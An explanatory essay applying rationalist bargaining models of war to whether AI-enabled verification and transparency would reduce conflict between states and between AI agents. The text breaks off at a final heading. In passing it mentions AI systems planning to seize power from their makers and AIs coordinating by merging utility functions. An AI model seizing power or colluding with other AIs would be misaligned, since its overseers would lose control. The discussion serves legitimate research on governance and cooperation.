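# Would AI-enabled transparency of intentions reduce conflict between states and between AIs?

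## Why rational rivals fight, and what it would mean to see their intentions

Rival governments seldom know for certain how strong the other side is, how much it would endure in a war, or what it will do next. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to remove much of that uncertainty. Governments might use AI systems to check whether a rival is keeping a treaty without either side revealing its secrets, and AI agents that act for people or firms might read one another's code before they make a deal. Whether this would reduce conflict depends on why rivals fight, and political scientists have a fairly exact theory of that.

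War kills people, costs money and often destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. It is puzzling that rational rivals fight at all, because they could agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce and avoid these losses. This is true even if each side expects to gain from war, since a settlement could give each side its expected gain with something left over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) turned this puzzle into a small model that has become the usual starting point for research on the causes of war.

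### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, say a territory of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also does harm worth cA to A and cB to B, in the same units as the territory. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 0.3, which means that A gets less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of this bargaining range, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs. If A were stronger, the range would shift but still exist. With a 0.9 chance of A winning, it would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would face a much worse deal but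 still prefer it to fighting.

Costs in this model are relative to how much each side values what is at stake. A state that cares intensely about the territory therefore has a low cost of fighting, even if it expects heavy casualties. This is how the model represents resolve, meaning how much cost a side will bear rather than concede.

Fearon needs three assumptions for the result. First, both states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither can like gambling for its own sake, so each would take half the territory for certain over a coin toss for all of it. Third, the territory must be divisible. He considers none of these very demanding, though he allows that Hitler may have liked gambling. If each side also knows everything the other knows, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, A will ask for 0.7 and B will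 accept these harsh terms rather than fight. Much of the hope people place in transparency depends on this result.

### How rational states miss a bargain

Private information is what one side knows, and the other does not, about its own strength or willingness to fight. It can hide the bargaining range or make it look larger than it is. For example, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while B, which has a weapon A has never seen, puts B's chance at 0.7. War would cost each side 0.1, so A wants at least 0.5 of the territory and B at least 0.6, and no split gives both. Shared optimism prevents a deal only when the two estimates exceed 1 by more than the combined costs of war. Here they sum to 1.3, an excess of 0.3, and the costs total only 0.2.

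Uncertainty about resolve can cause war even when the sides agree about strength. Suppose A's chance of winning is again 0.6, and A knows only that B's cost of fighting is either 0.1 (the resolute type, as theorists call it) or 0.3 (the reluctant type). A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is reluctant. If A demands 0.7, both types accept. If A demands 0.9, the reluctant type accepts and the resolute type fights, which gives A an average of 0.74. A therefore does better by demanding 0.9, even with a 40% chance of war.

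Fearon argues that a lack of information alone cannot cause war; the cause has to be whatever stops the sides from sharing it. B has an incentive to misrepresent its type. If A asked for less whenever B declared itself resolute, a reluctant B would make the same declaration, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that in this model an announcement B can make without risk or sacrifice changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least so long as A does not pick its demands at random. Signals that do involve risk or sacrifice, such as mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation in public, can carry information because a less resolute state would be afraid to send them, often because of the risk of war they create.

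His main example is July 1914. On 18 July, the German state secretary, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister truthfully warned Germany's ambassador to Russia that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the warning sounded just like the bluff Berlin expected.

The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan shows a different obstacle. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. His estimate was better informed, because Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces and few outsiders knew how good the reformed Japanese army was. According to Fearon, the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and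 Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining its plan in detail. An inspector whom both sides trusted could have overcome Russia's disbelief, but would also have had to vouch for Japan's strength without revealing the plan.

In a commitment problem, by contrast, both sides know there is a settlement they both prefer to fighting, but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe a promise of peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed once is dead and cannot retaliate. Fearon stresses that states in his commitment problems "understand each other's motivations perfectly" but have no way to bind themselves. He considers historically the most important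 case to be preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to grow weaker relative to its rival.

Fearon adds indivisible stakes as another possible explanation, but a weak one. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and two princes cannot easily share a throne. In principle, the rivals could still have compensated the loser with money or concessions on another issue, or drawn lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to allocate construction contracts. When states fail to do this, Fearon suspects the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the prize.

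### What the model leaves out

The argument so far assumes that each state behaves as a single, rational actor. Fearon chose this restriction deliberately and says that other causes of war matter too. One is a leader who enjoys the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. In the model, such a leader can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose that war itself is worth 0.15 to A's ruler, in glory or security of office, beyond any territory gained. A's cost of war is then −0.15, and its ruler will accept nothing below 0.75. B will still concede no more than 0.7, so the range is empty. Spite can have the same effect, because a side that values its rival's losses for their own sake may have no net cost of fighting. Seeing such motives clearly would not restore the range, although it might help the rival to prepare or the ruler's own citizens to object.

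Misjudgement is a harder problem for the hope that openness will bring peace. Fearon uses John Harsanyi's standard definition of rationality, under which two rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, but real military staffs may not. He argues that if private information about strength often caused wars, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimate of their own chances when an opponent stands firm. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He concludes that limited reasoning ability may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If so, two governments could open all their files to each other and still both expect to win. Better shared analysis might help them more than further disclosure.

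### Who expects transparency to bring peace

The claim about states comes mostly from people who work on AI governance, and it is usually modest. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether the parties can verify them. *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* (2026), a podcast episode from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, compares AI treaties to nuclear arms control, where rivals could not trust each other's promises but had technology to check them.

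AI could help states check things that they would never show to a human inspector from the other side. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes trusted AI intermediaries that would examine highly sensitive information but be unable to pass it on. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, makes a similar case for cryptography, which could let one state run an agreed computation on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct without showing the data. Some also hope that lie detection will become good enough to establish whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign.

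The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a version that depends less on looking into a rival's mind. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said that a government can see the situation another government faces, even when it can't know what that government is thinking. If experiments showed that advanced AI systems were planning to seize power from their makers, each government would have reason to believe that the other also wanted to slow down. Systems of mutual transparency could then let each side match the other's restraint step by step. He was more guarded when 80,000 Hours asked him in 2024 whether the United States and China could come to trust the same AI adviser. He said that each could train its own once AI technology is mature. While one side leads, however, the other cannot properly assess the leader's system, and the leader may refuse to hand over the software that gives it bargaining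 power.

The claim about AI agents is older and goes further. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the larger organisation is harder to supervise. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive, since they could build a third AI to act for both. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices. Such a merger would solve the problems of both private information and broken promises, because there would no longer be separate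 parties to hide information or break promises.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, they write that handing decisions to more advanced agents is "far from guaranteed to lead to more cooperative outcomes" and could make conflicts faster and larger. They add that even agents that solved humans' cooperation problems might face harder ones of their own, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other.

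The claim that better verification would allow deals that now fail is weaker than the claim that rational agents never fight once they both know who would win. The model supports the stronger claim only where missing information is the sole obstacle to a deal. In the gunslinger example, one may still be shot even though they know everything about each other.

### Four things that transparency might reveal

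"Transparency of intentions" covers several kinds of knowledge, which affect different parts of the model. Knowing a rival's capabilities, meaning its weapons, forces and technology, narrows disagreement about p. Satellites and inspectors supply much of this knowledge, though a photograph of a data centre does not show what the AI inside can do. Knowledge of a rival's resolve concerns the cost term. It is harder to get, because resolve depends on what leaders and populations value and how much they would endure, and a government may not be sure of its own. In the earlier example, A would have no reason to gamble on a demand of 0.9 if it knew it faced the resolute type.

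Present intentions are what an actor now plans to do, such as whether to use the troops at the border for an exercise or an invasion, or whether to honour a treaty it is signing. A lie detector that worked on heads of state could expose a planned attack or clear an innocent rival of suspicion, but it could not guarantee that plans would stay the same. If both gunslingers took a perfect lie detector test on Monday, each might truthfully say that he meant the other no harm. But if one turned his back on Tuesday, the other would have a new reason to shoot, and Monday's test would not protect against that.

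A decision rule determines how an actor will choose in future situations, including in response to what others do. "I will keep my forces where they are for as long as inspectors confirm that you keep yours" is such a rule. If a rival can see the rule and the actor cannot change it, the rule makes a promise binding, because it removes some of the actor's freedom to act on its incentives when they change. A gunslinger who was visibly incapable of shooting first would need no sheriff to vouch for him. A rival can learn what sort of opponent it faces from facts about capabilities, resolve and present plans, but those facts don't bind the opponent to act the same way if its incentives change.

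Game theorists have studied the idea in its purest form with computer programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the programs in such games as "mutually transparent commitment devices", and gives software code, the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and government constitutions as examples of such devices. The best-known program cooperates if its counterpart's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate in a one-off game in which ordinary players would both defect. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) treats this program as an extreme example of what greater transparency and greater power to commit can achieve.

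It matters that a rule is both visible and fixed, but outside such games a rule often has only one of these properties. Anyone can read a constitution, but a legislature can amend it and a strong president can ignore it. The weights of an AI model determine how it responds to a given input, but its owner can retrain the model or secretly replace it after an inspection. Seeing a rule that its holder can change at will reveals only the holder's present intentions. Fixing the rule gives a rival no reason to hold back unless the rival can see it.

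A visible, fixed rule can still lead to war. With the numbers used above, suppose A binds itself to fight if it gets less than 0.7, and B has bound itself to fight if it gets less than 0.5. They will go to war even though each can read the other's rule perfectly.

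## Theory: what happens when private information becomes visible

In Fearon's model, hidden strength or resolve leads to war because a state that doesn't know what its rival would accept may demand too much. Revealing the hidden information solves this problem in the simplest case. But the side that learns more may get all the benefit, and partial information can lead to wars that wouldn't have happened if that information had stayed hidden.

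### One offer to an opponent of unknown strength

Suppose A and B dispute a prize of size 1, and war would destroy 20% of it. A is either weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. The winner gets the remaining 0.8, so war is worth 0.32 to a weak A and 0.64 to a strong one. For B, war is worth 0.48 if A is weak and 0.16 if A is strong. Only A knows its type. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war.

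B's two sensible choices are to offer 0.32, which only a weak A accepts, or 0.64, which both types accept. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is weak, the low offer gives B a 60% chance of keeping 0.68 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.16, an average of 0.472. The high offer leaves B with 0.36 for certain. B therefore offers 0.32, and war follows 40% of the time. If B could see A's type, it would offer 0.32 to a weak A and 0.64 to a strong one, and there would be no war.

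Fearon describes the same trade-off for a state that seizes territory: the more it takes, the better it does if the rival gives in, but the more likely the rival is to fight. In the example, the low offer leaves B better off by 0.32 if A is weak and worse off by 0.20, the amount the war destroys, if A is strong. The gamble is worthwhile only if B thinks A is weak with a probability above about 38%. B is more careful when war is more destructive. If fighting destroyed 40% of the prize, B would gamble only if that probability were above 62.5%. At 60%, B would make an offer that both types accept, and there would be peace without transparency.

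### Who gains from a clear view

The table shows what each side gets when war destroys 20% of the prize, for two different beliefs that B might start with.

| Chance that A is weak | Can B see A's type? | Chance of war | Weak A gets | Strong A gets | B gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | 40% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.472 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.552 |
| 0.3 | No | 0% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.360 |
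| 0.3 | Yes | 0% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.456 |

When A is probably weak, seeing A's type raises B's average payoff by 0.08. This is everything saved by avoiding war, which would otherwise destroy 0.2 in 40% of cases. A gets none of the gain because B offers each type just enough to prevent a war.

When A is probably strong, B makes the high offer even if it cannot see A's strength, so there is no war for transparency to prevent. The only effect of transparency is that a weak A gets 0.32 instead of 0.64. B gains exactly what A loses, so B could not compensate A for becoming transparent and still come out ahead.

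A state with no plans to attack anyone might therefore still refuse inspectors if its rivals overestimate its strength, because they would offer it worse terms once they knew the truth. The example is extreme in that B can make a final offer. If the two sides instead shared equally what they saved by avoiding war, a strong A would get 0.74 and a weak A 0.42. A strong A would then welcome inspectors, but a weak A that had been passing for strong would still lose by letting them in.

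A weak A therefore has a reason to bluff, as the reluctant B did in the earlier example. Fearon notes that a state may also hide its strength so that a surprise attack can succeed, or hide its willingness to fight so that it does not look like the aggressor. Verifiable disclosure, which the other side can check, would let a state prove its strength without a dangerous signal such as mobilising its army.

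### What mediators can do without proof

A better bargaining procedure can sometimes substitute for transparency. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay derived results that hold for any procedure, including mediation and repeated offers, in which either side can reject the outcome and fight. They found that when states agree on the odds of victory and are unsure only of each other's costs of fighting, some procedures always end in peace.

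The earlier example of a resolute or reluctant B shows why. Both sides knew that A had a 0.6 chance of winning. A mediator could propose a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which would satisfy A and either type of B because each would lose something by fighting. There was a risk of war only because A could make a greedy final demand.

Private information about strength is harder to work around, because A's strength also determines what war is worth to B. A procedure that always avoided war would have to give a weak A as much as a strong one, because otherwise the weak A would imitate the strong one. With the numbers in the table, A would need at least 0.64, leaving B at most 0.36. If there is a 0.7 chance that A is weak, B expects 0.384 from fighting and will refuse that share, so no mediator can guarantee peace without proof of A's strength. Fey and Ramsay show that this problem arises generally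 when the costs of war are low, and that a third country can solve it with subsidies. Here, a payment of 0.024 to B for keeping the peace would be enough.

On this analysis, transparency about capabilities can do something skilled diplomacy cannot. The case for transparency about resolve is weaker, at least when both sides agree on who would win and neither can dictate terms.

### Why silence can give a weak state away

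A weak state may want to hide its weakness but be unable to. Around 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people may reveal private information without being forced to if they can prove it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold any of them or describe them vaguely but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible, and so assumes that whatever he withholds is bad news. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

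The argument carries over to military strength. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, each equally likely, and the two sides share equally the 0.2 they save by avoiding war. If A proves its strength, it gets 0.74, 0.58 or 0.42 respectively. If every type stayed silent, B would offer 0.58, the right amount for an A of average strength. The strongest type would then prove its strength to get 0.74. B would infer that a silent A was one of the two weaker types and lower its offer to 0.50. The middle type would then prove its strength to get 0.58. Only the weakest type would still be silent, so B would know that a silent A was weak. Economists call this unravelling.

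If a trustworthy means of proof existed and worked perfectly, refusing to use it would be an admission of weakness, so a treaty would not have to force anyone to accept inspection. A state that benefits from ambiguity would have to stop the technology from being developed at all.

But unravelling starts with the strongest type, which must have something to gain from proving its strength. If B can make a final offer, a strong A gets 0.64 whether it proves its strength or fights, so even a small disadvantage to disclosing is reason enough to stay silent. B would benefit from promising a strong A extra for disclosing, since B would otherwise lose 0.20 in a war with it. But A would have to trust B to keep that promise after B had seen the proof.

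### When strong states stay silent

Some facts are very hard to prove. A government can show an inspector a missile, but not how many casualties its citizens would tolerate. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, expects that even highly capable AI systems could face this problem. An AI with an explicit utility function might still find it difficult to prove how much that function favours peace over conflict. The only way to find out how willing a very complex AI civilisation is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of what it would do. If strong parties cannot prove their strength, others cannot infer that a party is weak from its silence.

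In other cases proof is possible but destroys the advantage it reveals. *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a podcast episode from the journal *International Security*, describes a state that tries to deter a rival by telling it about a powerful secret capability. The rival then fixes the weakness that the capability exploited, so the capability no longer works.

With the numbers above, a strong A will prove its strength only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than 12.5 percentage points. Suppose the proof shows B how to defend itself and reduces A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. A would then get a settlement of 0.58, less than the 0.64 it could expect from keeping the secret and fighting.

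Clifton points out that partial disclosure would solve this problem. If A could prove its chance of winning without revealing the technology behind it, unravelling would work again. This is the main attraction of AI intermediaries and cryptographic proofs that reveal only a conclusion. They might have helped Japan in 1904, when it could not demonstrate its strength to Russia without explaining its plan. Alternatively, A could disclose everything on condition that B first binds itself to an agreement and to not exploiting what it learns.

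Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, doubts that states keep military information private mainly because they cannot prove it. He notes that soldiers and leaders have found many easy and credible ways to reveal their capabilities. He argues that strong and weak states may both choose not to, because an enemy fights less well when it does not know what it faces. If an enemy learns that a state has excellent tanks but few aircraft, it knows what to buy and where to attack. Even a bare summary of a state's strengths could help an enemy, so any safe partial disclosure would have to reveal very little.

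Unravelling also fails if the other side doubts that proof was available. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can check even the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests, but does not build, a model in which the buyer does not know how much data the salesman has. States normally have this doubt about each other, because a rival cannot tell whether a state that shows nothing is weak or is strong but must keep its best weapon secret.

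### What a partial view does to the rest

Imperfect monitoring creates the same ambiguity. In the table's example, B might have a satellite that identifies a strong A half the time and otherwise shows nothing. If A originally had a 0.6 chance of being weak, the satellite cuts the risk of war from 40% to 20%, because B makes the high offer whenever it identifies a strong A and still gambles when it sees nothing.

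Now suppose there is a 30% chance that A is weak. Without the satellite, B always makes the high offer and there is no war. With it, B sees nothing 65% of the time, and then raises its estimate that A is weak from 30% to 46%, which is enough to make the low offer worthwhile. If A is strong but the satellite missed it, A fights, so the risk of war rises from zero to 35%. B's average result still improves, from 0.36 to 0.386, so B would want the satellite.

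Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that rational states build whatever they know about each other into the terms of their settlement. A state with a larger army gets a better deal, but the army does not explain why the two sides would fight. War must therefore result from the uncertainty that remains. Gartzke compares this to a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round. Once everyone had learned the hands, the likely losers would stop betting. He concludes that neither governments nor scholars can tell in advance which crises will become wars, because governments would already have adjusted their demands to any information that predicted war.

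Revealing an important fact may change who gets what without making war much less likely. For example, publishing the size of every army would not help if states were risking war on guesses about each other's willingness to fight.

Gartzke also says that identifying some opponents makes war less likely overall, because bargaining with them is safe. The satellite example shows that this is not always true, because B also changes how it treats the opponents it hasn't identified. Gartzke overstates the danger of small uncertainties, too. In his model, two states with equal chances of victory divide $100, and one makes an offer without knowing the other's cost of fighting. He says that an unidentified opponent is as likely to fight as to accept, even after the range of possible costs has narrowed.

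This would be right for evenly spread costs if the state making the offer lost nothing by fighting, but in his example it loses $20. If the other side's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, the best offer is $35, and 30% of opponents reject it. If better information narrowed the range to between $0 and $20, the best offer would be $50, and nobody would fight. Partial transparency can therefore prevent war if it leaves too little uncertainty for a low offer to be worth the risk. The satellite does not achieve this because, after a blank image, B's opponent may still be very weak or very strong.

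Better surveillance can also discourage voluntary disclosure. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when proof is burdensome to provide, better information from other sources can lead the informed party to disclose less, which can leave the receiver worse off. For example, a state that expects a rival's satellites to reveal its strength may not bother to invite inspectors, even though inspectors would have seen more.

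### Secrets that states create

In the examples so far, A already knows its own strength, but real governments often have to find out theirs. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies states that can pay to learn their own strength in private, as governments do with secret exercises and weapons tests.

In the original two-type example, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that A is weak, and A does not know its type either. A expects 0.448 from war on average. B offers exactly that and A accepts, so there is peace even though neither side knows A's type. But A has a reason to investigate, because if it found out that it was strong, it could reject the offer and fight for 0.64. Testing its strength before responding would raise A's expected payoff by about 0.077, so A will run the test if doing so lowers its payoff by less than that.

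Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when it is moderately hard for A to learn its own strength. If learning is too hard, A never learns, and both sides stay equally ignorant. If it is easy, A always learns, and B knows this. In between, B cannot tell whether A has learned. B may make a low offer that A would accept if it knew it was weak, but A has not found out, so it rejects the offer and war follows. AI that made it easier for governments to simulate their own wars could therefore make war more likely if each kept its results to itself.

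States also create private information when they arm. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) presents models in which two states start with no private information and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war. That would explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

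An example adapted from Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Investing in Failure* shows why states' arming decisions do not stay predictable. Two states secretly choose whether to arm, at a cost of 0.18. A mediator then proposes an equal split, worth 0.5 to each, which either can reject by going to war. An armed state gets 0.7 from fighting an unarmed one, which gets 0.1. Two armed states get 0.2 each. If both states were sure to stay unarmed, either could gain by arming and fighting, since it would get 0.52 after the cost of arming instead of 0.5. If both were sure to arm, either would do better by staying unarmed and getting 0.1 instead of 0.02. When both use the same strategy, the only stable outcome is for each to arm with a probability of 0.2. War then breaks out 36% of the time, and each state gets 0.42 on average.

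Letting two states see each other's weapons can remove the risk of war but still leave both worse off than secrecy did, because it makes an arms race certain. Suppose they can see each other's weapons and always settle, sharing equally whatever they save by not fighting. A state that arms alone now gets 0.8 of the prize and leaves the other 0.2, while two armed states get half each. Each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Both therefore arm, and each is left with 0.32 after paying for its weapons.

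Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, similarly warn that institutions that make disputes less likely to end in war can encourage states to arm. They treat war as a kind of punishment for getting into a dispute, and these institutions reduce that punishment. The extra arming may cancel out the benefit of brokering peace.

The example leaves out the possibility that a rival who sees a weapons programme might attack before it is finished. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a model he built with Alexandre Debs in which the threat of such an attack keeps the peace. A state whose decision to arm would be perfectly visible does not begin a large and rapid build-up, because it knows that doing so would provoke a preventive war. In the model, a build-up leads to preventive war only when the rival is unsure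 whether it is happening. A single inspection would not remove that uncertainty, because a state could start arming as soon as the inspectors had left.

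## Theory: commitment problems that remain under full information

Better information does not solve a commitment problem like that of Fearon's gunslingers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Both players would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. They already know everything about the game, so understanding each other better would not help them.

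In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) used models to ask why two sides might fight even when neither has private information. One reason he asked was the length of civil wars. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of combat, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do and how much it will endure, so private information is a poor explanation for why they keep fighting.

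### A war with nothing hidden

Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a territory that yields benefits worth 1 every year. Both value next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The winner of a war keeps the territory for good, but the war destroys 10% of its value. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so war is worth 7.2 to it and 1.8 to the rising state. Both states know all of this, and they also know that the declining state's chance of winning will be only 0.3 from next year on.

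Both states would prefer many settlements to war. If the declining state kept three quarters of the benefits every year, for example, it would have 7.5 and the rising state 2.5. But next year, war will be worth only 2.7 to the declining state. If the rising state makes the offers, it will then offer 0.27 a year instead of 0.75, and the declining state will have to accept. The rising state can promise now not to do this, but it will have no reason to keep its promise. The most it can credibly give is everything this year and 0.27 a year afterwards, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.43. The declining state therefore attacks now, because war is worth 7.2 to it.

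Which state makes the offers matters little. In Powell's version, the declining state makes them, and next year it would concede only the 6.3 that the rising state could get by fighting. This raises the declining state's best peaceful outcome to 4.33, still far below 7.2.

Fearon points out that a declining state may fight even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it wants to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power and what it would mean for Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. German leaders could have been certain that the Tsar meant such a promise and still have expected Russia to break it. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since Germany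 seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear did make Germany more willing to risk war.

In the example, when the rising state makes the offers, peace is possible only if the declining state's chance of winning next year is at least about 0.765. A slower decline is less dangerous. If the chance fell from 0.8 to 0.3 in equal steps over 15 years, the rising state could concede enough each year to prevent war, though it would have to give up 99% of the benefits in the first year. More destructive weapons also help prevent war, but with the sudden fall, war would have to destroy about 81% of the territory's value before the declining state preferred peace. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) similarly concludes that a threatened shift in power leads to war unless fighting would harm the declining state enough.

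Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, shows that Powell's condition for war is easier to meet when the rising state is initially weak, because the declining state then has more to gain by fighting at once. With the numbers above, a sudden fall of five percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning leads to war if that chance starts at 0.8, but not if it starts at 0.5.

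*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies Powell's argument to a country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Even if rivals believed that the country meant well now, they might still expect it to exploit that lead, or to want different things once it had so much power.

### Surprise attacks, strategic ground and prizes that cannot be split

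Power can also shift in the time it takes to negotiate. Suppose two evenly matched states each have a 0.6 chance of winning if they attack first and a 0.4 chance if the other does. If war destroys 10% of the prize, a surprise attack is worth 0.54 of its original value. The two states cannot both have 0.54, so at least one will be tempted to attack however they divide it. Each would do better with half the prize than with the 0.45 it could expect from a war that neither started by surprise, but neither can commit to not attacking first. Powell treats this as the same mechanism as preventive war. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own chance of winning may drop from 0.6 to 0.4.

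Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes war on its own. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about this advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of stable agreements, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Transparency could reduce this danger directly, because part of the advantage of striking first comes from surprise. If early warning changed the odds from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.53 and 0.47, a first strike would be worth about 0.48, and an equal split would hold. But surveillance that showed an attacker exactly where to aim could increase the danger.

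Some concessions shift power by making the other side stronger. Suppose one of two evenly matched states demands a mountain pass that would raise its chance of winning a war to 0.7. The pass has almost no other value. With the same yearly benefits as before, war is worth 4.5 to the state that holds the pass. That state would rather fight than give up the pass, because conceding would leave it with at most 3.43, even if it got all of this year's benefits in return, once its rival started making demands from a stronger position.

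Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Even if Stalin had wanted nothing else at the time, he could not have committed himself to making no further demands later.

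Fearon later showed that two equally patient states can avoid this kind of war by adjusting the border bit by bit, if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Powell found that war becomes possible when a small transfer of territory causes a large shift in power, as the loss of a mountain pass or a river crossing might.

Powell also disagrees with Fearon about prizes that cannot be divided. Suppose two states dispute a throne, and the first has a 0.6 chance of winning a war. If war destroys 10% of the prize's value, fighting is worth 0.54 to the first state and 0.36 to the second. Fearon mentioned drawing lots as an alternative to war. With the same odds, a draw would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both states would prefer it to fighting. But if the second state loses the draw, it gets nothing unless it fights, which would still be worth 0.36. Powell compares this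 with arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

The same reasoning applies to leaders who enjoy gambling, since they would prefer a lottery to a war that destroys part of the prize. Powell concludes that rational states fight for only two basic reasons, private information and commitment problems. Rivals could easily design a lottery that both can watch and neither can rig, but it is much harder to make the loser accept the result.

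### Insecure rulers and expensive peace

The commitment problem may be between rival factions within one country. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the prize. If A were a single actor, it would accept any share above 54%, and B would concede up to 64%. But suppose whichever faction rules A keeps 80% of what the state gets and gives the other faction 20% to prevent a coup. The current rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power under peace and a 90% chance if A wins a war.

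War is then worth 0.40 to the rulers. In peacetime, they can expect half of what A gets, so they would need a settlement that gave A 0.80, and B will not concede that much. The other faction could promise to treat the present rulers well if it took power, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in power. B may fully understand all of this and still be unable to solve the problem.

Powell describes a different problem that does not depend on a shift in power. Most models of war leave out peacetime military spending. Suppose two equal states each have an income of 0.5 a year and must each spend 0.08 of it on weapons to deter the other. Peace leaves each with 0.42 a year indefinitely. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning their combined income of 1, less the 10% that fighting destroys, and the winner no longer needs an army. Each state's expected income after the war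 is therefore 0.45 a year, so if the states are patient, both prefer war. They would do better still if both disarmed and kept the full 0.5, but each could then rearm and attack.

President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to pay indefinitely for forces strong enough to deter the Soviet Union, the expense might drive Americans to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, American leaders would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

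In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton (2023) compared military spending with estimates of the total costs of wars and concluded that arming costs more. This does not show that any particular pair of rivals would have gained by fighting, since the costs of a war fall most heavily on the countries that fight it. Coe's thesis, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), makes the stronger theoretical claim that peace can leave both sides worse off than war.

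In Powell's model, each state already sees what the other spends on weapons, but this does not make deterrence cheaper. Inspection would help if it gave each state enough warning to rearm in time, because both could then safely keep smaller forces.

### Why such wars would ever end

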